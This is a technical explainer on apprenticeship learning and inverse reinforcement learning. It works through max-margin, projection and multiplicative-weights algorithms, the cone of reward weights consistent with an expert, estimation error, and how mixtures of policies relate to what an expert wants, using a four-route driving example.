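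The max-margin step has one solution while the margin is positive, but usually has many when the margin is zero. The run from A ends with A and C on the list. The expert's advantage over C is 0 under every w, so the smallest advantage can't exceed 0. Any w under which C is worth at least as much as A reaches this maximum, and those vectors fill half the disc of permitted weights. They include (0.5, 0.5) and the zero vector. They also include (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.4), even though B beats C under both, because the algorithm never tried B in this run. The vector returned depends on the solver's internal workings.

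In general, the solutions at zero margin are all the weight vectors under which the expert does at least as well as every policy found so far. Adding policies to the list rules out more vectors. The run from B ends with B, C and D on the list. In this example, every remaining vector then makes C a best route, but many vectors remain.

Stopping slightly before the distance to the expert reaches zero makes the solution unique again, but hardly more informative. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the expert's feature expectations are (0.8, 0.6). Learners with feature expectations of (0.79, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.59) are both close enough to stop. The unit vector towards the expert is (1, 0) for the first learner, which puts all the weight on speed, and (0, 1) for the second, which puts it all on comfort.

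### Weights as an opponent's moves

Syed and Schapire obtain their weights from a game instead of a distance. The learner's opponent picks the weights that make the learner do as badly as possible compared with the expert. The weights must again be non-negative and add up to 1. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) treats such weighted averages of known functions as one of the two main classes of cost function in apprenticeship learning, alongside the linear combinations that Abbeel and Ng use.

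Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, runs for a fixed number of rounds T. It gives every feature a raw weight of 1 and divides by the total to get w. In each round it finds the best policy under w, computes that policy's feature expectations μ, and multiplies the raw weight of each feature i by

β raised to the power ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μE(i)) + 2)/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

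Since β is below 1, every raw weight falls, but it falls less for features on which the learner collects less than the expert. Dividing the weights by their total then shifts weight towards the features where the learner does worst relative to the expert. The algorithm returns a mixed policy that chooses each of the T policies with equal probability.

When the expert takes C, the opponent starts with w = (0.5, 0.5) and the learner also chooses C. The learner then matches the expert exactly on both features, so both raw weights shrink by the same factor and w stays at (0.5, 0.5) in every later round. The weights keep the ratio of 1 that they started with. If the raw weights had started at 0.6 and 0.4, the run would have ended with the same policy but with the weights (0.6, 0.4).

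The weights do move when the learner can improve on the expert. Suppose the expert takes A. The learner begins with C, which beats A by 0.8 on speed and by 0.6 on comfort, so the opponent gradually shifts weight to comfort. With T = 1,000, this continues for about 380 rounds, until comfort has twice the weight of speed and D becomes as good as C. From then on, play stays close to the solution given earlier for this expert, with weights near (1/3, 2/3). Under these weights, A is worth 0, less than any other route, so they can't explain why anybody would take it.

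Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights algorithm can also produce weights without an expert. They do this by setting μE to zero, which in the four-route problem gives the same calculation as for the expert who takes A. They tested this version in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstration came from a bad expert, who drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and had 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced this driving. Multiplicative weights learned to drive at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road, both with this expert and with none. The good driving came from requiring all weights to be non-negative, which built in the assumption that speed is good and crashes are bad.

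A weight vector whose entries sum to 1 can't be zero. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists multiplicative weights among the methods that avoid such degenerate answers, but notes that these methods can't always avoid ambiguous ones. The survey also repeats Syed and Schapire's comparison of speed, in which the number of rounds grows with ln k for their multiplicative-weights algorithm and with k ln k for projection. The difference is smaller once the constants are included. Without approximation errors, the bound for multiplicative weights is about 40 ln k/((1 − γ)²ε²), and the smaller of the bounds for projection is k/((1 − γ)²ε²), so multiplicative weights has the lower bound only above roughly 220 features.

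*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* describes the max-margin, projection and multiplicative weights algorithms as games between a player who sets costs and a player who chooses policies. In max-margin and projection, the cost player picks the weights that work best against the learner's record so far. In multiplicative weights, the cost player only adjusts the previous weights a little. In all three, the policy player finds the best policy from scratch in every round. In the scheme from *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), both players take small steps, which avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time.

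### Weights as a classifier

The game also explains why the algorithms keep a record of earlier policies. Suppose the opponent looked only at the learner's latest route. It would choose (−0.2, 0.6) against B, and the learner would switch to D. The opponent would then choose (0.8, −0.4), and the learner would return to B. They would repeat this loop forever without reaching C.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this point in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where he compares max-margin with a proposal of his own. In his description, Hugh is the human expert, Arthur is the reinforcement learner, and Eva is the support vector machine that produces the weights. Eva learns to distinguish Hugh's strategy from every strategy Arthur has tried, and Arthur looks for a strategy that Eva will classify as Hugh's. Christiano prefers to call Eva's output a classifier, but he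 considers "reward function" reasonable too, since the output should converge towards at least a sufficient criterion for human-like performance. Ho and colleagues similarly describe the cost functions in apprenticeship learning as distinguishing the expert from all other policies.

A good classifier needs features that differ between the two groups, and these may have little to do with what the expert wants. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. Eva, the classifier, may adopt the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained on that rule tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

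The same thing happens in the four-route problem if the learner's car can't take route C. The closest it can get to the expert's feature expectations is (0.6, 0.4), a mixture of B and D, and w stays at (0.2, 0.2) however long the algorithm runs. The equal weights come from the slope of the line between B and D, the two routes this car can combine. If the expert's true weights are (0.6, 0.4), the mixture earns a reward of 0.52, while always taking B would earn 0.60.

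Christiano's remedy is for the expert to inspect the classifier and change the demonstration. If Eva recognises humans by the stars they collect, Hugh stops collecting them but continues to play for points, and Eva trains again. Christiano suggests that with linear weights, Hugh might read the coefficients to see which features identify him as human.

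## All the weight vectors that explain the same expert

The weights that an algorithm returns depend on the policies it tried. The set of all weights that explain the expert depends only on the feature expectations of the expert and of the other possible policies, so we can work it out without running either algorithm. The size of this set doesn't matter for imitating a driver, but Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it matters for learning what the driver cares about.

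### A cone of weights

The consistent set contains every w that solves the inverse problem, w·μE ≥ w·μ(π) for all π. Each policy contributes one inequality, w·(μE − μ(π)) ≥ 0, which restricts w to one side of a line through the origin (or a hyperplane, with more than two features). Mixed policies add no further restrictions, because an expert who does at least as well as two policies also does at least as well as any average of them. Comparing the expert with the corners of the attainable set is therefore enough.

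If w satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of w, and so does the sum of any two vectors that satisfy them. The consistent set is therefore a convex cone, called the normal cone of the attainable set at μE. It contains every direction in which no attainable point lies further out than μE. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use normal cones to describe all the rewards that fit an expert. For an expert who simply maximises reward, they prove that a reward makes the behaviour optimal exactly when it lies in the normal cone. Their theorem also covers experts who obey safety constraints or prefer to randomise.

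Other papers have their own names for this set or close variants of it. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the rewards under which a policy is optimal its "behavioral equivalence class", and credits the half-space description to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. This class can be smaller than the consistent set, because the policy must also be optimal in states that the expert never reaches. In operations research, inverse optimisation looks for a cost vector that makes an observed solution optimal, as *Inverse Optimization* (2015) describes. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (2020) calls the full set of such vectors the "admissible set".

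Comparing the expert with every corner is hopeless when there are 3 to the power of 100 of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the set with a linear program instead. For rewards that depend only on the state, it gives each state s a number v(s) such that, for every action,

v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ · (expected v of the next state).

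Any v that satisfies this condition gives an upper limit on the reward any policy can collect from each state. The expert is optimal under w exactly when one of these v, averaged over the starting states, equals w·μE. A task with a hundred states and three actions needs 300 inequalities and one equation. With the weight on speed fixed at 1, a solver can find the smallest and largest weights on comfort that satisfy them.

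### An expert at a corner

For the driver who takes C, there are three inequalities. Write s for the weight on speed and c for the weight on comfort.

- C is at least as good as B if −0.2s + 0.6c ≥ 0, so c is at least a third of s.
- C is at least as good as D if 0.8s − 0.4c ≥ 0, so c is at most twice s.
- C is at least as good as A if 0.8s + 0.6c ≥ 0, which follows from the other two.

Every ratio of comfort weight to speed weight from 1/3 to 2 therefore explains this driver. At a ratio of 1/3, the driver would give up three units of comfort for one of speed, and at a ratio of 2, the driver would give up two units of speed for one of comfort. The earlier runs ended at ratios of 0.75 and 1, which are both inside this range.

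When plotted, the consistent set is a 45-degree wedge, an eighth of all directions. Its two edges are perpendicular to the sides of the attainable set that meet at C. The sharper the corner, the wider the wedge. The range depends as much on the routes the driver rejected as on the one they took. For example, if there were a fifth route at (0.9, 0.4) and the driver still chose C, the lower limit would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

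Assuming a linear reward also narrows the set. If each of the four routes could have any reward, the choice of C would show only that C has the highest reward, which is true in a quarter of all directions.

### An expert on an edge and an expert in the interior

Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin between B and C. The feature expectations are (0.9, 0.3), halfway along the side from B to C. The expert's value is the average of the values of B and C, so it is the maximum only if both routes have the maximum value. This requires s = 0.8s + 0.6c, or c = s/3. The weights must also be positive, because (−3, −1) makes B and C equally bad and A better than both. The bias of the coin doesn't matter, as long as the expert sometimes takes each route.

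Now suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.4), which is inside the attainable set and away from all its sides. Take any w other than zero. A short step from (0.5, 0.4) in the direction of w ends at another attainable point, and that point has a higher value under w. Some policy therefore beats the expert under every non-zero w, and only w = (0, 0) is consistent. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) gives the same result for inverse optimisation. (A suitable lottery over the four routes produces such an expert, and the next section takes up what it would mean.)

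The table shows the consistent weights in each case and the policies that are best under them.

| Expert's feature expectations | Position | Consistent weights | Best policies under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | corner | comfort ÷ speed from 1/3 to 2, and zero | C alone, if the ratio is strictly inside the range |
| (0.9, 0.3) | side from B to C | comfort ÷ speed of 1/3, and zero | B, C and every mixture of them |
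| (0.5, 0.4) | interior | zero only | every policy |

The zero vector makes every policy equally good, so the last column omits it except in the bottom row. When the expert is at the corner, almost any of the possible weights lead a learner back to C, even though the weights themselves are uncertain. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves in general that a corner is the only best solution exactly when the weight vector lies strictly inside its cone. For the expert on the edge, the ratio of the weights is certain but doesn't determine the behaviour. A learner who plans with the correct weights of (0.75, 0.25) may take B every time and get no comfort, because B and C are both worth 0.75. Kim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of dimensions. For any reward in the relative interior of the set, the optimal points are exactly those in the smallest face (a corner,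 edge or larger flat part) that contains the expert.

### Indifference and mistakes

With two features, one tie between two policies fixes the ratio of the weights. With k features there are k − 1 independent ratios, and each tie fixes at most one of them. The weights are therefore determined up to scale only if the expert mixes at least k policies whose feature expectations don't all lie in a smaller flat part of the boundary. If the expert is at a corner, the cone has all k dimensions. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* notes that one condition for uniqueness, that the cone is a single ray, fails at every corner when there are at least two dimensions.

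If we draw a driver's weights at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two routes with different scores tie for best is zero, so an optimal driver almost always ends up at a corner. Even a driver who is indifferent between two routes may not use both. Someone with weights of (0.75, 0.25) could choose B on every trip out of habit, and an observer would then learn only that comfort has at most a third of the weight of speed.

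Mistakes can also move an expert's feature expectations off a corner of the attainable set. A driver who usually takes C but sometimes takes A by mistake has feature expectations inside the set, and no non-zero weights make that behaviour optimal. The learner's performance guarantee still holds for such an expert, but the inequalities that define the consistent set require the expert to be optimal.

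Kim and colleagues allow for an expert's mistakes by accepting every reward under which the expert falls short of the best policy by at most a stated slack. The weights need a fixed size for this, because any expert is nearly optimal under weights close to zero. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the expert at (0.5, 0.4) falls short by at least 0.23 under every choice of weights. No weights are accepted with a slack of 0.2, while a slack of 0.3 allows ratios from 0.29 to 2.67. When the expert makes no mistakes, slack makes the weights less certain. For the driver at C, a slack of 0.1 widens the range of ratios from between 1/3 and 2 to between 1/7 and 3.

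Several imperfect experts together can leave a smaller set of possible rewards than any one of them does alone. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They intersected the demonstrators' sets and selected one reward from the intersection. Under that reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A smaller gap means that the selected reward comes closer to favouring the right behaviour, but it doesn't measure how close that reward is to the true one, because many rewards may favour the same behaviour. The method also requires an upper limit on each demonstrator's mistakes, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice.

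### Scale, zero and directions without effect

The consistent set is large for several reasons, and only one of them reflects real uncertainty about the expert's priorities.

Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, so (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 5) rank them all identically. Fixing the length of w, or the sum of its entries, removes this freedom without losing information about trade-offs.

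**The zero vector** fits every expert, so it must be excluded, either separately or by the same rule that fixes the scale. Once it is excluded, the interior expert has no consistent weights.

Some rules exclude more than the zero vector. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, every ratio from 1/3 to 2 still explains the driver at C, but no weights explain a driver who takes A, because the rule excludes people who like neither speed nor comfort.

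Some changes to the weights don't affect how routes are ranked. Suppose we add a third feature, discomfort, equal to 1 minus comfort. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) on speed, comfort and discomfort rank the routes in the same way as (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0, −0.5). Each step from one vector to the next subtracts 0.25 from the weights on both comfort and discomfort. Since these two features always add up to 1, each step lowers the value of every route by 0.25. But the ratio of the comfort weight to the speed weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, although the driver's preferences haven't changed.

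The 64 region features in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment also add up to 1 in every state, because the learner is always in exactly one region. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.01 to all 64 weights raises the value of every policy by exactly 1, so comparisons between policies stay the same. But the ratio between two weights of 0.02 and 0.01 falls from 2 to 1.5, so only the differences between weights are meaningful. Abbeel and Ng also ran a version that used only the features of regions with non-zero reward. In that version, the features add up to 0 in regions without reward, so adding a constant to the weights does change comparisons between policies.

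The attainable set is flat in these cases, and the consistent set contains the whole line perpendicular to it, even for an expert in the middle of the attainable set. Excluding the zero vector doesn't exclude the other vectors on this line, which are equally uninformative. Kim and colleagues give each combination of state and action its own reward and require the rewards to add up to 1, but they point out that a constant reward still meets this requirement.

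Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards on states have the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. They treat the freedom to add a constant to every state's reward as "merely representational" and remove it by setting one reference state's reward to zero.

When rewards can depend on actions, more changes to the reward leave the comparison between policies unaffected. One such change, called potential shaping, assigns any number η(s) to each state, adds η(s) to the reward there, and subtracts γ times the expected η of the next state. Over a whole trip, each subtraction cancels the next addition, and only η of the starting state remains. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. Unlike adding a constant, shaping depends on the transition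 probabilities, so it may affect how policies compare when the road changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, without safety constraints or a preference for randomising, every reward that fits an expert consists of a shaping term plus arbitrary penalties on actions the expert never takes. A linear reward can use only the combinations its features can express.

**The width of the cone**

Even without all the freedom described so far, every ratio from 1/3 to 2 still fits the driver at C. This remaining range is uncertainty about the driver, because people with ratios of 1/3 and 2 would choose differently if offered a suitable fifth route.

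### Errors in the expert's feature expectations

If a driver in the four-route problem mixes B and C, an estimate of μE from recorded trips always lies on the line between B and C. If 54 of 100 trips use B, the estimate is (0.908, 0.276), and the only consistent ratio is still 1/3. But if the observer records three trips and all happen to use B, the estimate is the corner B, and any ratio up to 1/3 fits.

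In a task with random traffic or faulty sensors, the estimate can move in any direction. Suppose the driver always takes C. These estimates are all within about 0.05 of the true (0.8, 0.6):

| Estimate | Position | Comfort ÷ speed that fits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | corner C | 0.33 to 2 |
| (0.79, 0.60) | just inside | none, only w = 0 |
| (0.84, 0.63) | outside, beyond C | 0.25 to 2.27 |
| (0.81, 0.58) | outside, beyond the side from B to C | 0.33 to 0.50 |

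If an error moves the estimate inward, no non-zero weights fit. If it moves the estimate outward, weights can fit even when C isn't the best route under them. In the third row, for example, a ratio of 0.3 fits but favours B. The estimate in the last row rules out equal weights on speed and comfort, although a driver with those weights would take C. The range in this row is narrow because of an error of 0.01 in speed and 0.02 in comfort, not because the weights are known precisely.

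One way to handle imperfect data is to find the weights whose best solution lies closest to the observations. *Quantile Inverse Optimization* (2019) explains that an optimal vector for this problem is perpendicular to a side of the feasible region. For an estimate of (0.79, 0.60), the closest side of the attainable set runs from C to D, and the ratio is 2. For an estimate of (0.80, 0.59), the closest side runs from B to C, and the ratio is 1/3. An error of 0.01 can therefore put the ratio at either end of its true range, depending on which feature is off.

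If an estimate lies outside the attainable set, the difference between it and its projection onto the set always lies in the normal cone at the projected point. In the earlier example of faulty sensors, the estimate (0.84, 0.63) gives the difference (0.04, 0.03). This vector is consistent with C, but the sensor error alone determines where it lies in the cone.

A slack as large as the possible error is safer. Suppose the estimate is within η of μE and the true weights have length 1. By Cauchy-Schwarz, replacing μE with the estimate changes the expert's value under the true weights by at most η. If the expert is optimal under those weights, the estimate's value is within η of optimal, so a slack of η can't exclude them. For the estimate (0.81, 0.58), the error is about 0.022. Allowing that much slack widens the range from 0.33–0.50 to 0.29–2.05, which contains the whole true range.

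### What the whole set still shows

A statement about the expert's priorities follows from the behaviour if it holds for every non-zero vector in the consistent set. The next table applies this test to each of the four routes.

| Route taken | Consistent weights | Angle | Sign of speed | Sign of comfort | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s ≤ 0 and c ≤ 0 | 90° | zero or negative | zero or negative | unknown |
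| B | s ≥ 0 and c ≤ s/3 | 108° | zero or positive | unknown | speed |
| C | s/3 ≤ c ≤ 2s | 45° | positive | positive | unknown |
| D | c ≥ 0 and c ≥ 2s | 117° | unknown | zero or positive | comfort |

The four angles add up to 360 degrees, so every weight vector makes at least one route optimal. A driver who takes C definitely likes both speed and comfort, and the choice limits the possible ratio of the two weights, but we can't tell which weight is larger. A driver who takes D definitely gives comfort more weight than speed, but may like or dislike speed.

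*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of the set of rewards that fit the data, with a smaller volume meaning tighter identification. But volume alone doesn't determine whether the set is small enough to answer a particular question. In the table, route D leaves the widest wedge and route C the narrowest, yet we know which of the two weights is larger only for D.

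With more features, no one can inspect the set by eye, but a linear program can test a statement about the weights by searching for a consistent vector that violates it. To test whether comfort has at least as much weight as speed, for example, the program maximizes s − c over consistent vectors of limited size. If the maximum is zero, the statement holds for every consistent vector.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* interprets such a set for a small grid with white and grey cells. Every weight vector that explains the policy gives both colours a negative reward, and makes grey bad enough for the policy to go around a grey cell when it starts from the top right. The signs can be inferred here because adding a constant to both weights would change the best policy. In Abbeel and Ng's 64-region grid, adding a constant to every weight would not change the best policy, so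 behaviour could show that one region is better than another but not whether a region is good or bad in itself.

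## What a mixture of policies says about the expert

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return every policy they found during the run, because often no single policy matches the expert. To match the expert, a learner has to work out what proportion of the time to use each one. These proportions depend on where the algorithm started, just as the reward weights do, so they are not a reliable description of what the expert wants.

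### Two ways to finish

When the algorithm stops, for every w of length 1 or less, at least one policy on the list has a value no more than ε below the expert's. That policy may be different for each w, and the learner doesn't know the true w. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to proceed.

One is for a person to examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiments. The other is a quadratic programme that finds the proportions λ₁, λ₂ and so on that minimise

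‖μE − (λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + …)‖₂,

where no proportion is negative and all of them add up to 1. The mixed policy with these proportions lies within ε of μE, so the performance guarantee covers it. Abbeel and Ng call the proportions "mixture weights", but a mixture weight belongs to a policy, while an entry of w belongs to a feature.

The projection algorithm can also track the proportions as it runs, so no quadratic programme is needed. In the version by Zahavy and colleagues, each round multiplies the existing proportions by 1 − α and gives the new policy a share of α.

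The learner doesn't need the whole list. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. With 15 features, a list of 31 policies can therefore be cut to at most 16. A person who wants to pick one policy can also use the shorter list. For any w, the weighted average value of its policies is within ε of the expert's value, so at least one of them has a value no more than ε below the expert's.

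### A run with an interior expert

Suppose the expert in the four-route problem has feature expectations of (0.5, 0.4). This point is inside the attainable set, so only w = (0, 0) makes the expert optimal. The projection algorithm still produces non-zero weights in every round. Starting from A, it goes through these rounds:

| Round | w | Comfort ÷ speed | Distance to expert | Route found | Mixture after the round |
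|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.640 | C | 64% C, 36% A |
| 2 | (−0.012, 0.016) | −1.33 | 0.020 | D | 62.4% C, 35.1% A, 2.5% D |
| 3 | (0.00077, 0.00064) | 0.83 | 0.001 | C | 62.5% C, 35.0% A, 2.5% D |

After one round, the mixture of C and A has feature expectations of (0.512, 0.384), which is 0.02 from the expert's. The mixture is slightly faster and less comfortable than the expert, so the next w penalises speed and rewards comfort. Adding a little of D overcorrects, and both weights become positive again. The algorithm would stop in round 2 with a weight ratio of −1.33 if the tolerance were 0.1, and in round 3 with a ratio of 0.83 if it were 0.01.

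A run from B starts with w = (−0.5, 0.4), finds D, and continues with w = (−0.05, −0.05), which penalises both features and makes A the best route. The closeness of the ratios in rounds 1 and 3 is therefore not enough to show that the algorithm is settling on an answer.

The large share of A in the first run is also due to the starting point. No reward selected A in those three rounds. The learner happened to start with A, and A's low scores helped bring the average down from C to the expert's level. The mixture therefore doesn't show that the expert wants a slow and uncomfortable trip about a third of the time.

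If a person picks a policy from the list instead, it may not resemble the expert's behaviour at all. The list from the first run contains A, C and D. Someone who values speed and comfort equally would pick C, which is worth 0.70 to them, compared with 0.45 for the expert's behaviour. That choice reflects their own preferences and adds no evidence about the expert's.

### Many mixtures match the same expert

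The max-margin algorithm finds the same routes as projection in these runs. Starting from A, it ends with A, C and D on its list, and the quadratic programme matches the expert exactly with 62.5% C, 2.5% D and 35% A. Starting from B, it ends with B, D and A, and matches the expert exactly with 50% B, 40% D and 10% A. C, the main route in the first mixture, never appears in the second run. In both runs the final margin is zero, and the only weight vector that achieves it is (0, 0).

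These are two of infinitely many exact matches. To get from the second mixture towards the first, add 10 percentage points to C and 4 to A, and take 8 from B and 6 from D. The shares still add up to 100%, and neither the average speed nor the average comfort changes. Repeating this produces every exact mixture of the four routes:

| Route | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 35% |
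| B | 0% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 62.5% |
| D | 2.5% | 40% |

The same shift shows why Carathéodory's theorem holds. If a mixture uses all four routes, we can shift the shares in either direction until one reaches zero, which leaves a mixture of three. Such a shift always exists when a mixture has more than k + 1 policies.

Ziebart and colleagues criticise feature matching because it is ambiguous when the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal. Matching that behaviour then requires a mixture of policies, many different mixtures match it, and Abbeel and Ng propose no method for choosing between them. All these mixtures have the same value under any reward weights w, so the performance guarantee gives no reason to prefer one of them as a description of the expert.

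### Averaging the weights behind a mixture

Each policy that the algorithm adds is the best one under some weight vector w. Averaging these vectors using the mixing proportions can give conflicting descriptions of the same expert, depending on the starting policy. In the max-margin run from A, C is best under (0.78, 0.62) and D under (−0.6, 0.8), both scaled to length 1. A has no vector because it was the starting policy. Multiplying the vectors by the shares of C and D and adding the results gives about (0.47, 0.41), so the expert seems to like speed and comfort almost equally. In the run from B, the same calculation gives about (−0.38, 0.18), so the same expert seems to dislike speed.

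Neither average reproduces the expert's behaviour. An agent with the first set of weights would always take C, and an agent with the second would always take D. No other way of averaging would work either, because no single non-zero weight vector makes an interior expert optimal. C is best under one reward and D under another, but a mixture of the two routes doesn't have to be best under a mixture of the two rewards.

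### No trip has to resemble the expert's

Matching compares averages over trips. A driver who travels at 50 km/h on every trip has the same average speed as a mixture that travels at 100 km/h on half its trips and stands still on the rest. If speed is the only feature, the match is exact, although no trip in the mixture resembles the driver's.

This can also happen with the four routes. Suppose the expert takes A on 30% of trips, B on 10%, C on 50% and D on 10%, which gives feature expectations of (0.5, 0.4). The mixture from the run starting at B matches these exactly but never takes C. If used to predict the expert's next trip, it would give zero probability to a route the expert takes half the time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues contrast Abbeel and Ng's mixtures with their own model in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. Their model always gives the training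 behaviour a non-zero probability.

### Turning a mixture into one policy

A mixed policy is awkward to describe because the car behaves differently from trip to trip even when road conditions are the same. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that any mixed policy has an equivalent stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

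Their construction counts visits. Let xʲ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy πⱼ takes action a in state s. These counts are called the policy's occupancy measure. If the mixture uses πⱼ with probability λⱼ, the stationary policy is

π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ xʲ(s, a) / Σₐ′ Σⱼ λⱼ xʲ(s, a′).

The numerator is the mixture's average count for action a in state s, and the denominator is its average count for all actions there.

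Suppose a car starts in the left lane and γ = 0.9. One policy moves right at the first step and then stays there. It has a count of 1 for moving right from the left lane, and spends a discounted total of 9 in the right lane. The other policy never changes lane, so it has a count of 10 for staying left. If the mixture uses each policy half the time, the stationary policy moves right from the left lane with probability

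0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 1/11,

and stays in the right lane once it gets there. Its expected right-lane total is 4.5, the same as the mixture's. Simply averaging the two policies' action probabilities would make the car move right with probability 1/2 at each step, and the right-lane total would be about 8.2. That average gives too much influence in the left lane to a policy that leaves it immediately.

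The proof relies on a balance equation. For any policy, the visits to a state equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from other states and from the state itself:

Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s. Every occupancy measure satisfies this equation and has no negative entries. Both conditions are linear, so an average of occupancy measures satisfies them too. Syed and colleagues prove that any x satisfying them is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy obtained by dividing x(s, a) by the total for s. The converted policy therefore has the mixture's average counts. Value is a weighted sum of these counts, and so are the feature expectations, as Zahavy and colleagues add when they restate the theorem.

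Converting the mixture to a stationary policy keeps the averages but can change individual trips. Under the mixture, the car either moves right immediately or never does, whereas under the stationary policy it moves right at a random time, after 11 steps on average.

Converting the mixture to a single stationary policy doesn't help find the expert's weights. The conversion formula uses the mixture's proportions and the visit counts, not w. The converted policy also has the same feature expectations as the mixture, so exactly the same weight vectors are consistent with both. In the lane example, the right-lane total can be anything from 0 to 9. At 4.5, only a weight of zero on the right lane makes the policy optimal, whether the car tosses a coin once or at every step. Conversion also doesn't remove the choice between mixtures. In the four-route problem, each trip has only one decision, so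 drawing a route at the start is already a stationary policy, and all the exact mixtures remain available.

### Apprenticeship learning as one linear programme

The balance equation also makes it possible to search for a good policy directly. Abbeel and Ng had mentioned a linear programme over visit rates as a direction for future work, and Syed and colleagues developed one. Like Syed and Schapire's earlier algorithm, it assumes that the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Its variables are the counts x(s, a) and a number B, and it maximises B subject to the balance equation, x(s, a) ≥ 0 and

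B ≤ μᵢ(x) − μE(i) for every feature i,

where μᵢ(x) is the learner's total of feature i. B is therefore the learner's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. Dividing the optimal counts by the total for each state gives a stationary policy.

For the expert at (0.5, 0.4), the largest possible B is about 0.233. The learner reaches it by taking route C eleven times in twelve and route D otherwise, which beats the expert by that amount on both speed and comfort. This policy doesn't match the expert, because the assumption about the weights lets the learner do better. Syed and colleagues note that anyone who doesn't want to assume that the features are desirable can add the negative of each feature to the list. B then can't be positive, and maximising it minimises the largest difference from the expert, which is again a form of matching. In the four-route problem, every mixture that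 matches the expert exactly is then optimal. The simplex method, a common way to solve linear programmes, would return either the mixture with 50% route B or the one with 62.5% route C, because it stops at corners of the set of solutions.

Syed and colleagues tested the programme on square grids like Abbeel and Ng's and compared it with multiplicative weights. They measured the seconds each method took to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, averaged over ten trials. One version of multiplicative weights used policy iteration, a standard way of solving a decision process, and returned a mixture. Another version solved a linear programme in every round and returned a stationary policy.

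| Grid | Regions | Multiplicative weights, mixed | Multiplicative weights, stationary | Single linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

The single programme was fastest on every grid, by a factor of about 100 when there were 2,304 regions.

The linear programme did less well in a driving simulator with experts who were each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. One drove fast but kept hitting cars and leaving the road, another only avoided collisions, and the third only stayed on the road. The fast expert's driving had an average value of 8.25 over 10,000 random weight vectors. Learning from that expert, the linear programme reached 8.84 and multiplicative weights reached 9.83. The other two experts gave similar results. Syed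 and colleagues explain that when several policies are better than the expert, the linear programme fails to choose well among them. The fast expert already has the highest possible speed total, so B can't exceed zero. Any policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other features reaches that maximum, so the programme's objective doesn't favour a safer one.

The programme returns no weights, but every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses the dual to obtain reward weights. For the expert at (0.5, 0.4), the dual weights are (1/3, 2/3). Under them C and D are both worth 2/3 and the expert's behaviour is worth 0.43, so these weights don't explain the expert. For an expert who takes C, the dual has many solutions, in which the ratio of the comfort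 weight to the speed weight takes every value from 1/3 to 2, and the solver returns one of them.

Planning with the dual weights can also fail to recover the policy that the original programme found. Under (1/3, 2/3), a planner may take D every time and fall 0.5 short of the expert on speed. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues observed in their experiments that designing a policy indirectly through the reward was less stable than optimising the policy directly.

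### Experts who really do mix

One objection is that people's behaviour really is a mixture. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues describe a driver who tries to get to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. The proportions of the mixture would then be facts about the driver.

But they would be facts about how often the driver has each intention, and an observer can't learn those from average feature totals. The expert who takes C half the time and the one who never takes C can both have feature expectations of (0.5, 0.4). To distinguish them, an observer has to look at the individual trips, but feature-expectation matching uses only the average over trips.

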